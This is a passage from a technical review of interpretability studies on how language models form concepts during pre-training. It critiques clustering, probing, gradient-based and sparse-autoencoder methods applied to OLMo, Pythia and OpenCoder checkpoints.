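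The authors take the agreement as support for their account because several independent measurements show the same two phases, but it undercuts the claim about order. If the model had formed its concepts before reorganising its representations, a measure of reorganisation should lag behind AMI. Instead, effective rank and sparsity changed fastest during the period that the authors assign to concept formation. The simplest explanation is that most things in the network change quickly at the start of training, when the loss is also falling fastest.

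That leaves the movement of the best layer as the only change placed mainly in the second phase, and the paper describes this movement inconsistently. The main text puts the move from layer 29 to layer 23 between steps 100,000 and 500,000, though one caption has it starting at layer 28. In an appendix caption, the authors describe semantic processing as moving "upward during rapid learning" (towards the input, where layer numbers are lower), with reorganisation coming afterwards. If some of the movement happened during the rapid phase, the two stages overlap.

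### How much did the best layer move?

The best layer is the one with the highest AMI, so it can move a long way when very little else changes. Suppose that at step 100,000 AMI is 0.450 at layer 29 and 0.445 at layer 23, and that at step 500,000 the values are 0.555 and 0.560. The best layer has moved from 29 to 23, but AMI rose by about 0.11 at both layers, and the difference between them changed by only 0.01. It would be misleading to summarise this as semantic processing migrating towards the middle of the network.

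The first checkpoint, at step 1,000, has a worse problem because its highest AMI is near zero. No layer matches the human categories, so chance determines which layer scores highest. That layer should not count as the start of a migration.

Still, the movement may not all be noise. If the curve were flat, random variation would move the best layer up about as often as down. If the best layer instead fell fairly steadily over dozens of checkpoints, as the paper's description of the trend implies, then training did raise the AMI of earlier layers relative to later ones. The size of that change matters a great deal, but it can't be worked out from the layer numbers 29 and 23 alone. That would require the AMI of both layers at both checkpoints.

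Even a large tilt would have more than one explanation. In the finished models, AMI usually peaks in the middle-to-late layers and then declines towards the output. The last layers prepare a prediction of the next token, and the word likely to follow "This is a robin" has little to do with birds. If layer 29 became more specialised for prediction during training, while layer 23 improved along with the rest of the network, the maximum would move to layer 23 even though no processing had moved there. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the reported numbers as well as the efficiency account does. AMI at each layer could help to distinguish the two. A larger gain at layer 23 than at its neighbours would favour the efficiency account, while a drop at layer 29 would favour specialisation for prediction.

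The choice of test also matters. In finished models, the authors also tested whether typical members of a category, such as robins among birds, lie closer to the category's name. The layers with the highest AMI did worse on this test than the static embeddings, the vectors a model looks up before its first layer. The layer that best separates birds from other categories can therefore be poor at representing which birds are typical. If the authors had tracked typicality through training, they might have reported a different best layer and a different migration.

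### Word vectors with no layers

Shani and colleagues report that Word2Vec and GloVe, two much older methods, reach AMI scores that rival those of the best layers of modern language models. This is the most awkward comparison for the study. Neither method has attention or a stack of layers. Each learns one fixed vector per word from the words that tend to occur near it, so "bat" has the same vector in every sentence.

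The modern models' own static embeddings do well too, with a mean AMI of about 0.45, compared with about 0.55 at the best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reaches 0.60, which equals or exceeds the scores of models a hundred times its size. The authors conclude that the layers enhance a structure already present in the embeddings.

At the end of the first phase, OLMo-7B's best layer scored about 0.45, which is what a typical fully trained model scores on its token embeddings, before any layer has run. The rise from 0 to 0.45 could therefore mean that the model had learned the kind of word statistics that Word2Vec captures, without the transformer having built anything more abstract. A grouping in the token embeddings can also persist in the residual stream into later layers.

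A grouping inherited from the embedding lookup should be clearest near the input, but OLMo-7B's best layer early in training was very deep, so the layers were probably contributing something. Running k-means on the static embeddings at each checkpoint would show how much. If those embeddings reached 0.45 only late in training, the early rise must have come from the layers.

AMI can still measure whether a model groups nouns as people do. Co-occurrence may be enough to learn that robins and sparrows belong together, in which case the models and Word2Vec should give similar results. But the phrase "concept formation" suggests more than AMI measures.

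### The robustness checks

The authors tested several of their choices, and the results are reassuring as far as they go.

| Choice tested | What the authors varied | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | eight sentence templates | eight finished models, OLMo-7B not among them |
| Combining token vectors | all the word's tokens, first token, last token, or whole sentence | the same eight |
| Random start of k-means | several seeds | finished models |
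| Agreement score | normalised mutual information and the adjusted Rand index, two alternatives to AMI | finished models |
| Selection of checkpoints | 6 against all 57 | OLMo-7B during training |

Averaging all the word's tokens gave the most consistent results, and the template "This is a {word}." was a stable choice across model families. The alternative scores largely followed the same pattern as AMI. The AMI profile across layers hardly changed from one random k-means start to another, so k-means itself is unlikely to explain why the best layer migrates.

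Almost all of this evidence concerns finished models. Clusters are weak early in training, and one would expect the prompt or the random start to affect weak clusters most. The one check made during training supports the general shape of the AMI curve but also shows the fluctuations. If the clustering is as stable on checkpoints as on finished models, different seeds can't explain these fluctuations. They would then be real differences between the weights of neighbouring checkpoints, and they would affect the best layer too.

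Changing the prompt could especially affect the migration. "This is a" is usually followed by a noun, and layers close to the output will be predicting whatever comes after it. In "Examples of {word} include", one of the eight templates, the words after the item cannot affect its vector, but the words before it differ from "This is a". If the best layer still moved from 29 to 23 with that template, the result would be considerably stronger.

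### One model, one run

No other group appears to have published a replication or direct critique of the OLMo-7B analysis. The closest work on the efficiency account is *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression*, which reports that pre-training leaves models close to the theoretical limit of compression for predicting text. This fits the general idea that training discards what a model doesn't need. But the paper concerns information useful for predicting the next sequence, not clusters of nouns or the layers that hold them, so it can't confirm that concepts form first and migrate later.

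The same study found that open-weight models each compress differently, probably because their data and training recipes differ. A trajectory from one run of one model may therefore not hold for others. In a second 7-billion-parameter model, the best layer might move towards the output or stay where it is, and the existing evidence gives little basis for predicting which.

Repeating the study would take little compute by the standards of this field, because it requires only running 1,049 short sentences through each checkpoint, with no new training. Shani and colleagues have published the human data. Pythia would be a natural choice because its early checkpoints cover the period before OLMo-7B's first one, and comparing its eight sizes would show whether the movement depends on depth. But its runs are too short to reach the supposed second phase, so testing the migration would need one of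 the longer runs, such as Olmo 3's.

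## Probes and loss gradients across checkpoints

The OLMo-7B study did not fit any probes, so it does not show when its concepts first became decodable. Earlier studies fitted a probe at every checkpoint to see when a model acquired particular linguistic concepts. Chiang, Huang and Lee did this in 2020 for ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, and Liu and colleagues did it in 2021 for RoBERTa, another relative. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2023) tracked the probes' subspaces by their principal angles, in addition to the probes' scores.

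Wang and colleagues point out that using probe scores to date when a concept forms assumes that the scores track what the model is learning, which nobody has validated independently. The most obvious worry is that the probe does some of the learning itself.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can score well by memorising which label goes with each word. Selectivity corrects for this by subtracting the score of a second probe trained on random labels.

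*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed this correction and called the random version a control task. The researcher gives each word a random label and keeps it fixed across sentences, so "robin" might always count as a verb and "eat" always as an adjective. These labels have no linguistic basis, so a probe trained on them can learn them only by memorising words. If two probes both get 95% of the real labels right, but one gets 60% of the random labels right and the other 90%, their selectivities (real accuracy minus random accuracy) are 35 and 5 points, and the second probe's 95% could be mostly memorisation. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

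*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) criticises control tasks for giving a word the same label everywhere, even though a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. It argues that this makes the control an unnaturally easy problem, best solved by pure memorisation. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) instead count the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, and argue that this needs less tuning of the probe.

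*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. A prompt-based probe scored 94% on parts of speech and 74% on the control, making it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the other experiments suggested the opposite. A probe can recover the control's random labels because each word always has the same label and the activations contain the word's identity. This contradicts the assumption behind control tasks that random labels can't be present in the activations.

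Wang and colleagues had the same problem with two of their concepts: a word's distance from the word it depends on grammatically, and its depth in the sentence's parse tree. Both depend much more on context than on the word itself, so random word labels were easier to decode than the real ones. Selectivity was therefore negative at every checkpoint, though it rose steadily during training.

A selectivity of 0.2 is hard to interpret as an amount of knowledge. The point in training when selectivity rises fastest is safer to interpret, because the control scores in this study barely changed during training, and subtracting them doesn't move the steepest part of the curve.

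### Measuring how sensitive the loss is to a concept

A probe score can't show whether training is still acting on a concept. Wang and colleagues tried to measure this from the gradient of the loss. The residual stream at "robin" in layer 3, for example, is a vector with $d$ entries. The gradient $g$ also has $d$ entries, each giving the rate at which the next-token loss changes with the corresponding entry of the activation. For any unit vector $u$, the slope of the loss along $u$ is $u^\top g$.

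That slope is positive at some tokens and negative at others, so in a plain average the values would partly cancel. Squaring them first avoids this. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is a matrix that holds the average squared slope for every direction at once:

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^\top, \qquad u^\top G u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (u^\top g_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of token positions, up to eight from each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. If $u^\top G u$ is large, small movements along $u$ change the loss a lot.

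The probe supplies the concept's directions. A probe for $C$ classes has $C$ weight vectors, but adding the same vector to all of them changes no prediction, so only $C-1$ directions matter. That is one direction for birds against fish, and 15 for the study's 16 parts of speech. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning these $k$ directions, the share of the squared gradient that falls within them is

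$$\pi = \frac{\text{tr}(U^\top G\, U)}{\text{tr}(G)}$$

On average, $k$ directions chosen at random would capture a share of $k/d$. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model $d$ is 1,024, so 15 random directions capture about 1.5%. Wang and colleagues call the log-ratio of the two shares Optimization Engagement:

$$\text{OE} = \log_2 \frac{\pi}{k/d}$$

A value of 0 means that the concept's directions capture no more than random ones, and each extra unit means twice as much. The authors then repeat the calculation with the directions of a control probe and subtract:

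$$\text{Concept Energy} = \text{OE}_{\text{real}} - \text{OE}_{\text{control}}$$

Both probes have the same number of directions, so $k/d$ cancels, and Concept Energy is simply $\log_2(\pi_{\text{real}}/\pi_{\text{control}})$.

The subtraction matters. Fitting part-of-speech probes on a fraction of the data raised the peak of Optimization Engagement to between 1.7 and 3.1 times its full-data value but hardly changed the peak of Concept Energy.

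The effects are mostly modest. From step 64 onwards, the median Concept Energy for parts of speech in the 410-million-parameter model was 0.38, which means the loss was about 30% more sensitive to the real directions than to the control's. For categories of verb, such as motion or communication, the median was 0.10, or 7% more. Token frequency had the largest median, 1.01.

### Twelve concepts at nineteen checkpoints

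The study covers two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, at 19 checkpoints from step 1 to step 143,000, with the step number roughly doubling each time. Five of the 12 concepts are statistics of short word sequences, such as how common a token is or how likely it is to follow the previous one. Four are grammatical, including part of speech, and three concern meaning: named entities, noun categories and verb categories.

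During the first 32 steps, Concept Energy was close to zero. It was positive in 55% of measurements in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one, not much above the 50% expected by chance. From step 64 onwards, these figures were 87% and 90%.

To compare dates, Wang and colleagues used the steepest-rise rule for decodability and the first clear peak for Concept Energy. A peak counts as clear if it stands above the valleys on both sides by at least a quarter of the curve's range, or if it stands three-quarters of the range above one valley and at least 5% above the other. They then averaged the dates over layers on a log scale, giving more weight to layers with higher Concept Energy.

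Under this rule, the energy event came before the decodability event for most concepts, but two other ways of dating the energy event weaken this result. The table gives the number of concepts for which the energy event was earlier than, tied with, or later than the decodability event.

| Energy event | Decodability measured by | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | selectivity | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
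| First clear peak | raw probe score | 10 / 2 / 0 | 10 / 1 / 1 |
| Highest point of the curve | selectivity | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Step by which half the total energy has accumulated | selectivity | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

The half-total rule gives later dates because energy usually stays positive long after its first peak. The difference is larger when layers are counted individually instead of averaged. In the smaller model, energy came first in 201 of the 288 combinations of layer and concept under the first-peak rule, but under the half-total rule it came first in 93 and second in 139. These results suggest that the loss usually becomes sensitive to a concept early, but that much of the sensitivity appears when the concept becomes decodable or later.

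Part of speech fits the hypothesis awkwardly. Its energy curves are the cleanest in the study, with exactly one peak in every layer of both models. Yet it is the only concept that tied in the smaller model, and in the larger model energy came second in 13 of 16 layers.

Some of the longest leads, however, look like artifacts of the dating rule. For verb categories in the smaller model, energy led by a factor of about 530 or more in a quarter of the layers. That factor matches an energy peak at step 256 and a steepest rise in decodability between the last two checkpoints, at steps 128,000 and 143,000. Those checkpoints are so close together on a log scale that a small change in the probe's score produces a slope six times steeper than the same change would elsewhere. If the score had been rising slowly throughout training, noise could easily have determined the date of its steepest rise.

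The rules also favour "energy first" because they date decodability by its rise per unit of log step, which gives extra weight to later steps, but date energy by its height. If Concept Energy were exactly the rise in decodability per step, and that rise were proportional to $t\,e^{-t/700}$ at step $t$, energy would peak at step 700, while the rise per unit of log step would peak at step 1,400. At the study's checkpoints, the rules would date energy to step 512 and decodability to step 1,414, so energy would count as first even though it was only the slope of the decodability curve.

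Concept Energy is not the speed of learning, so this doesn't explain the result away. The authors also used the peak of the curve, which creates a bias in the other direction because a curve rises before it peaks. A simulation with the same checkpoints and rules would show how many of the 11 early dates to expect by default.

### The refitted part-of-speech probes

The same probe weights determine both the decodability score and the directions used for Concept Energy, so a quirk in one fit could affect both curves and create a relation between them. To test for this, Wang and colleagues split the part-of-speech training sentences for the 410-million-parameter model into two halves and fitted separate probes on each. They took the energy date from one half and the decodability date from the other, then swapped the halves.

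The events tied in both directions. In one pairing, for instance, decodability rose most steeply at step 382 and energy peaked at step 421. The step at which energy peaked was reproducible, and was the same in both halves for 23 of 24 layers.

This is reassuring about the measurement but helps little in determining the order of events. In this model, part of speech was the only concept whose events had originally tied. The authors did not refit the probes for any of the 11 concepts in which energy came first, which are the ones where a dependence between the two curves would matter.

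### Subject–verb agreement and behaviour

For one further concept, the authors tested the model's behaviour as well as fitting probes. They fitted the probes on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet look rusty", in which at least one noun between the subject and verb differs in number from the subject. The probe uses the activation just before the verb to predict whether the verb will be singular or plural. They measured behaviour by how often the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a benchmark of sentence pairs.

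In the 410-million-parameter model, Concept Energy peaked at step 357, between the steps given for decodability (297) and behaviour (1,414). The peak was close enough to the decodability step to count as a tie. Loss sensitivity therefore preceded behaviour by about two checkpoint intervals, but it did not precede decodability.

The gap between the probe and behaviour may be smaller than it appears. A rule that uses only the last word before the verb gets 84.7% of these cases right, presumably because that word is often a noun with the wrong number, so the opposite number is correct. The probe reached 93% at around step 1,000. Its steepest rise, at step 297, could partly reflect this shortcut, and the subject's own number may have become decodable somewhat later. The control labels don't rule this out because they are random, so the shortcut can't predict them.

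The word-sequence statistics show another difference between behaviour and decodability. Early in training, a language model's predictions approach the frequencies of single tokens and then move away from them. They were closest at step 256 in the 410-million-parameter model and at step 128 in the 1-billion-parameter model. A token's frequency stayed highly decodable for the rest of training, even though the models no longer predicted by frequency alone.

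### Does "geometry first" contradict "concept first"?

Wang and colleagues describe their result as geometry preceding decodability. They use "geometry" to mean how sensitive the loss is to small movements of an activation. This sensitivity depends on the arrangement of the activations, the weights that process the activation afterwards, and the next token. It can change while every distance between the activations for birds and fish stays the same, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the OLMo-7B result, even though it sounds like the reverse.

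The results fit easily into one history of training. For example, with invented step numbers, the loss might become sensitive to the bird direction at step 300, a probe might first detect *bird* at step 700, and birds and fish might keep moving apart until step 50,000. Whether the geometry changes before or after the concept forms would then depend on which geometry we mean. The results also come from periods of training that barely overlap. For the concepts with distinct classes, such as part of speech, Concept Energy in the 1-billion-parameter model mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000. Step 1,000 is about 2 billion tokens into a Pythia run, which is before the first OLMo-7B checkpoint in the clustering study.

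The study counts against a narrower claim, that the loss becomes sensitive to a concept's direction only after a probe can find it. For most concepts, the loss showed some sensitivity earlier. But the Concept Energy curves also changed late in training, and about 45% of them had more than one clear peak. For token frequency in the smaller model, the curve reached its highest point after the steepest rise in decodability in 19 of 24 layers, typically after more than 100 times as many training steps. The loss geometry therefore changed long after the concept was decodable, although the authors warn against treating Concept Energy as evidence that the model uses a concept.

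### When probe accuracy reaches its ceiling

Soon after its steepest rise, probe accuracy can reveal little further change. Our example with two invented clouds showed that accuracy can flatten while the clouds keep moving apart, and in real models accuracy reaches its ceiling very early in training.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) studied OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming, across two trillion tokens of training. The concepts are Python constructs, such as the *for* loop. One set of prompts uses the word "for" to start a loop, and another uses it in other roles, mostly inside comments, strings and names. Wilam fitted a linear probe to the residual stream at "for" to distinguish the two sets, then tested it on code patterns left out of the fitting data.

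In the untrained network, the median probe accuracy over 164 concepts was 0.653. It was above 0.5 presumably because even random layers carry some information about the surrounding code. At the first trained checkpoint, after 1,000 steps (4.2 billion tokens), it was already 0.998. Wilam also tried a harder distinction, between "for" in a loop and "for" in a list comprehension (a one-line way of building a list), and the probes were nearly perfect at that by the same checkpoint. The order in which things happened before then can't be determined from these checkpoints.

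Wilam instead reads the model's neurons directly, meaning the 147,456 units inside its feed-forward networks. The profile gives each neuron's average activation on the loop prompts minus its average on the prompts where "for" has another role. Wilam divides this difference by the neuron's standard deviation on ordinary code, at the same kind of position, so that neurons can be compared. A value of 2 means that the neuron's average activation is two of these standard deviations higher on the loop prompts than on the others. Wilam generates the whole set of prompts twice and uses the difference between the two profiles as a unit of noise.

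| Measurement | Untrained | 4.2 billion tokens | 84 billion | 2,034 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median probe accuracy | 0.653 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Median probe margin (distance from the decision boundary) | 3.2 | 13.8 | 16.5 | 14.8 |
| Size of the response to *for*, raw activations | 15.7 | 184.5 | 143.0 | 96.0 |
| Size of the response to *for*, relative to ordinary variation | 30.2 | 239.6 | 270.9 | 251.5 |
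| Extra loss from deleting a concept's neurons (median of 16 concepts) | not reported | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The profile kept changing after accuracy had flattened. It moved by a median of 8.6 noise units between the first two trained checkpoints, which were 1,000 steps apart, and still moved by 3.6 over a 1,000-step interval around step 20,000.

It's harder to say whether this was sharpening. The raw response to *for* fell by almost half, while the response relative to ordinary variation rose a little and then fell back. For most concepts the two measures moved in opposite directions over training, because the neurons' ordinary variation was shrinking too. A researcher could therefore report that the same concepts grew stronger or weaker, depending on the unit. Wilam recommends raw units for size. The probe margin, the closest measure of the separation between two clouds, rose and then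 fell, ending 7% above its value at the first trained checkpoint. Neither curve looks like the steady late sharpening one might have expected.

The last row of the table shows a more striking change. Wilam deleted the 5% of neurons that responded most to a concept and measured the loss at positions where Python's grammar fixes the next token. The row gives the increase in loss beyond that caused by deleting a random set of the same size. The median rose more than sixfold while probe accuracy stayed about the same. With only 16 concepts, the intervals are wide, from 0.02 to 0.14 at the first trained checkpoint and from 0.10 to 0.70 at the end. If the trend is real, OpenCoder came to depend more on these neurons long after the concepts were decodable.

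The companion paper, *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026), reports that the loss at those fixed positions reaches its floor within the first 4% of training, but the set of neurons carrying each concept is still changing at the last checkpoint. Deleting the neurons identified at 84 billion tokens did no more detectable damage to the final model than deleting random neurons. Wilam estimates that if the set had abruptly settled at any point from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens, the analysis would have detected it in 99% of cases.

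This is among the better evidence that a model can keep changing how it represents a concept after acquiring it. The reorganisation doesn't look like a separate stage, though, because it has no starting or finishing point. Wilam followed the model at a constant learning rate, and the neurons might settle if the rate fell, as it usually does towards the end of a run.

The neurons that contribute to a concept can also change while the concept's direction stays the same. Different sets of neurons can add the same vector to the residual stream, so if one set takes over from another, the layers that read the stream may be unaffected. Wilam measured one model on one programming language, and in the case of *for* in particular, the two sets of prompts also differ somewhat in the surrounding code.

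### How much noise can a probe tolerate?

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson fits a linear probe on clean activations, then adds increasing random noise to the test activations until the probe's accuracy falls below 60%. The noise level at which this happens is the critical noise, and a low value means the representation is fragile.

The two-cloud model shows what this measures. With a distance $D$ between the centres and a scatter of $s$, adding noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ reduces accuracy to

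$$\Phi\left(\frac{D}{2\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

This equals 60% when $\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$ is about $2D$. If the clouds are well separated, $s$ hardly matters and the critical noise is roughly twice the distance between the centres, so it can keep growing after accuracy reaches 100%. But it is measured in raw units, so doubling the length of every activation also doubles the critical noise.

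Reblitz-Richardson tested whether a probe could distinguish sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman" at the 37 early checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, which cover 76 billion tokens. Mean accuracy rose from 59% to 94% by step 4,000 and was 95% at step 36,000. Between those two steps, the mean critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7, which looks like a large change that the accuracy scores barely reflect.

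Most of the fall in critical noise was due to a change in scale. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to a standard size at each checkpoint, the critical noise rose only slightly, from 13.8 to 15.0. Without rescaling, the average over the same 16 layers fell by a factor of four, so the activations within layers must have been shrinking during training. These results don't fit the author's conclusion that the problem affects only comparisons between layers and that raw values are safe for following one layer through training.

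The rescaled result also bears on the question of late sharpening. The separation between the two kinds of sentence, relative to the overall size of the activations, seems to have stayed nearly constant from step 4,000 to step 36,000. In this case, the concept became decodable and its separation then mostly stopped growing, at least within the first 76 billion tokens.

Critical noise can still distinguish models whose probe accuracy is nearly the same. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the step-1,000 checkpoint on moral fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements like "Stealing is wrong", or on text by Darwin. Probe accuracy ended at 74% or 75% each time. After correction for scale, critical noise was 1.37 with the repeated statements and 1.75 and 1.87 with the two natural texts. The interval for the difference between the fables and the repeated statements only just excluded zero.

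The study also dated four kinds of distinction by the step at which mean accuracy reached 70%.

| Distinction | Step at which accuracy reached 70% | Accuracy of a classifier that sees only which words occur |
|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded word or neutral word | 1,000 | 86% |
| Positive or negative adjective | 2,000 | 80% |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | 5,000 | 63% |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical word order | 6,000 | 59% |

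The earlier the date, the more easily the answer can be predicted from the words alone. As Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, it would therefore be risky to infer from the dates that the model learns moral words before grammar. The evidence that the model represents moral meaning in context comes from a transfer test on the finished model. Probes fitted on three types of sentence scored 85% on a fourth type that shared almost none of their contrasting words, while the classifier that uses only words scored 60%.

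For this contextual distinction, the probe's best layer settled at layers 8 to 10 of 16 soon after the concept became decodable and stayed there until the last of the 37 checkpoints, with no sign of layer migration. This doesn't contradict the OLMo-7B study, which reports migration after more than 400 billion tokens.

Reblitz-Richardson also compared where a probe reads moral information best with where that information affects the output, in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model. The effect on the output was measured by causal tracing, which damages the input and then restores activations one layer at a time to see which of them repair the output. The two measurements peaked in different parts of the network. Reblitz-Richardson calls this an uncontrolled exploratory observation, not a result, because the probe's best layer changed with the random seed and the tracing had no control to show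 that its effect was specific to moral information. If a controlled experiment confirmed the gap, a shift in a probe's best layer during training would not by itself show that the model had started using the concept at a different layer.

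## Sparse features followed across checkpoints

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find features that no researcher thought to test for. But an ordinary SAE is trained on a single checkpoint, so following a feature through training requires a way to tell whether a feature at step 10,000 is the same one that appeared at step 1,000.

A feature's firing pattern (which tokens activate it, and how strongly) and its decoder direction can both change between checkpoints. A bird feature could keep firing on "robin" and "owl" while its direction changes, or it could keep its direction and stop firing on "penguin". A tracking method has to treat some property as fixed to recognise the feature, and that property will tend to look stable in the results.

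### Three ways to track a feature

One way to follow features across checkpoints is to start training each checkpoint's SAE from the weights of the previous one. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, beginning with an SAE trained on the untrained checkpoint and continuing to the end of the run. Feature 500 at one checkpoint therefore develops from feature 500 at the checkpoint before. This saves a lot of computation, since in one run the first SAE needed 300 million tokens and the later ones only 5 or 15 million each. It also keeps each feature close to its previous direction, although the feature's meaning can still change. Before training, one feature fired on "firm" in both "issued a firm threat" and "landscape design firm", but by the end it fired only on the business sense.

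Another approach is a crosscoder, which learns one set of features for several checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints, and Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained them on two or three at a time. If $a_t(x)$ is the activation for token $x$ at checkpoint $t$, a crosscoder computes

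$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t E_t\, a_t(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat{a}_t(x) = D_t\, f(x) + c_t$$

Here $E_t$ and $D_t$ are the encoder and decoder weights for checkpoint $t$, $b$ and $c_t$ are constants, and $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero. Each feature has a separate decoder direction at each checkpoint but only one strength per token, which the crosscoder computes from all the checkpoints together. This design makes a feature's firing pattern almost the same throughout training.

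The last approach is to train a separate SAE at each checkpoint and match the features afterwards. Stecher and colleagues correlated the firing of every feature at one checkpoint with that of every feature at the next, over the same 20,000 token positions. They then chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation and accepted each match whose correlation was at least 0.5. That threshold is fairly loose, since at 0.5 one feature's firing accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other's.

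| Method | What connects two checkpoints | Likely effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE carried forward (Xu and colleagues) | Each SAE starts from the previous one's weights | Directions may appear to change too little |
| One crosscoder (Ge and colleagues; Bayazit and colleagues) | A single firing pattern for all checkpoints | A change in firing may look like one feature dying and another being born |
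| Separate SAEs, matched later (Stecher and colleagues) | Similar firing | Features whose firing changes drop out, and directions include any disagreement between SAEs |

### Directions that keep moving after the meaning settles

Xu and colleagues report mainly on layer 4 of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. In the training run they describe, they used every checkpoint up to step 22,000 and every fifth one after that. They repeated the analysis on two other sizes of Pythia and on two replicas of GPT-2, an older language model.

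They have two definitions of when a feature forms. One is a score, which they compute from the model's activations. For each feature, they take the 25 tokens that activate it most strongly at the end of training. At every checkpoint they then compute the average cosine similarity between those tokens' activations, and subtract the average for random tokens:

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\text{sim}}(\text{the feature's 25 tokens}) - \overline{\text{sim}}(\text{random tokens})$$

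Features for a single token, such as "century", scored high even before training. This is to be expected, because every "century" starts from the same vector in the lookup table, so the token's activations will be similar across contexts even in a random network. Features for broader concepts started low, rose gradually and levelled off. Xu and colleagues conclude that most features form gradually, without an abrupt transition.

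The score measures how tightly a group of tokens clusters, so it reflects geometry as well as whether a concept has formed. It also depends on how similar random tokens are to each other. In one of the GPT-2 models, almost all activations pointed the same way early in training. If the 25 tokens have an average similarity of 0.99 and random tokens have 0.98, the score is only 0.01, even if a probe could easily tell them apart. Because the tokens come from the final checkpoint, a category that was tightly clustered at step 10,000 but no longer represented at the end would have no feature, and so no curve.

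The other definition is more relevant to the order of events. A feature counts as formed from the checkpoint at which its meaning becomes stable and remains so until the end of training. A person determines that meaning by reading the contexts that activate the feature most strongly and describing what they have in common. Xu and colleagues also plot each feature's decoder direction across checkpoints and find that it often keeps turning after the feature has formed. The directions settle only late in training.

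This is evidence that a concept can form before its direction settles, if formation is judged by a person reading the firing pattern. Each SAE starts from the previous one's directions, which biases the method against finding that directions change. But training an SAE for another 15 million tokens can turn its directions even if the model hasn't changed. Continuing to train an SAE on a single checkpoint for the same number of tokens would show how much.

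Xu and colleagues also tracked features backwards from an SAE for the final checkpoint and found broadly the same formation and alignment. This makes it unlikely that the pattern arose because early features used up the SAE's capacity before later ones could appear. But the backward run involves the same additional training at each checkpoint, so it doesn't address the problem created by that training. Because Xu and colleagues compare raw directions, a rotation of the whole space would also count as drift.

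### One crosscoder over 32 checkpoints

Ge and colleagues study the middle layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Their 32 checkpoints include all 20 that Pythia offers before step 10,000. They measure a feature's strength at each checkpoint by the length of its decoder vector, and find two main groups of features. Features in the first group exist in the randomly initialised network, weaken suddenly and recover around step 128, and then fade. Features in the second group begin to form around step 1,000 and usually last for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

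They describe the period before step 1,000 as a statistical learning stage. The model's predictions quickly approach the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, and the loss approaches the lowest value possible for a model that uses only those frequencies. A feature learning stage follows. The same pattern appeared in two more Pythia runs with different random starts and in a replica of GPT-2.

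More complex features tended to peak later. Another language model rated 100 features for complexity, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of the peak, so timing accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. The order was clearer among the feature types that Ge and colleagues identified by rule. Features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features, which help the model continue a sequence it has already seen, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

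Given the gap in Pythia's checkpoints just before it, step 1,000 is only an approximate date. It may also be late, because a crosscoder's sparsity penalty can hide weak features. In a simplified version, a feature contributes a vector of length $m$ to the activation at some checkpoint, and the crosscoder reproduces it with length $r$. The loss for that checkpoint is

$$(m-r)^2 + \lambda r$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The best choice is $r = m - \lambda/2$, or zero if $m$ is less than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature that grows steadily in the model has a much more abrupt start in the crosscoder:

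| Real length $m$ | Share of final length | Crosscoder's length $r$ | Share of final length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 0.1 | 7% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 0.3 | 20% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 1.5 | 100% |

Ge and colleagues use a penalty that is weaker for strong activations but still pushes weak ones towards zero. They also rescale the model's activations to the same average length at each checkpoint, so a feature can appear to weaken because something else in them has grown. This happened in the GPT-2 replica, where information about a token's position dominated the early activations and made the initial features look weak.

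Ge and colleagues checked that vector length is a sensible measure by fitting probes to predict whether each feature was active. Probe error had an average correlation of −0.87 with decoder vector length, so features with longer vectors tended to be easier to decode. But a correlation across the whole run would remain high even if every measured onset were a few checkpoints late.

Concepts can become decodable before step 1,000, as subject–verb agreement seems to have done in Wang and colleagues' probes. A model may therefore have learned something about a concept even if the crosscoder has no feature for it in the statistical stage.

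### A turn at the moment of birth

Ge and colleagues also found that most features changed direction sharply around step 1,000, to nearly a right angle from their earlier directions. After that they turned more gradually, and at the end of training their directions still resembled those just after the sharp change.

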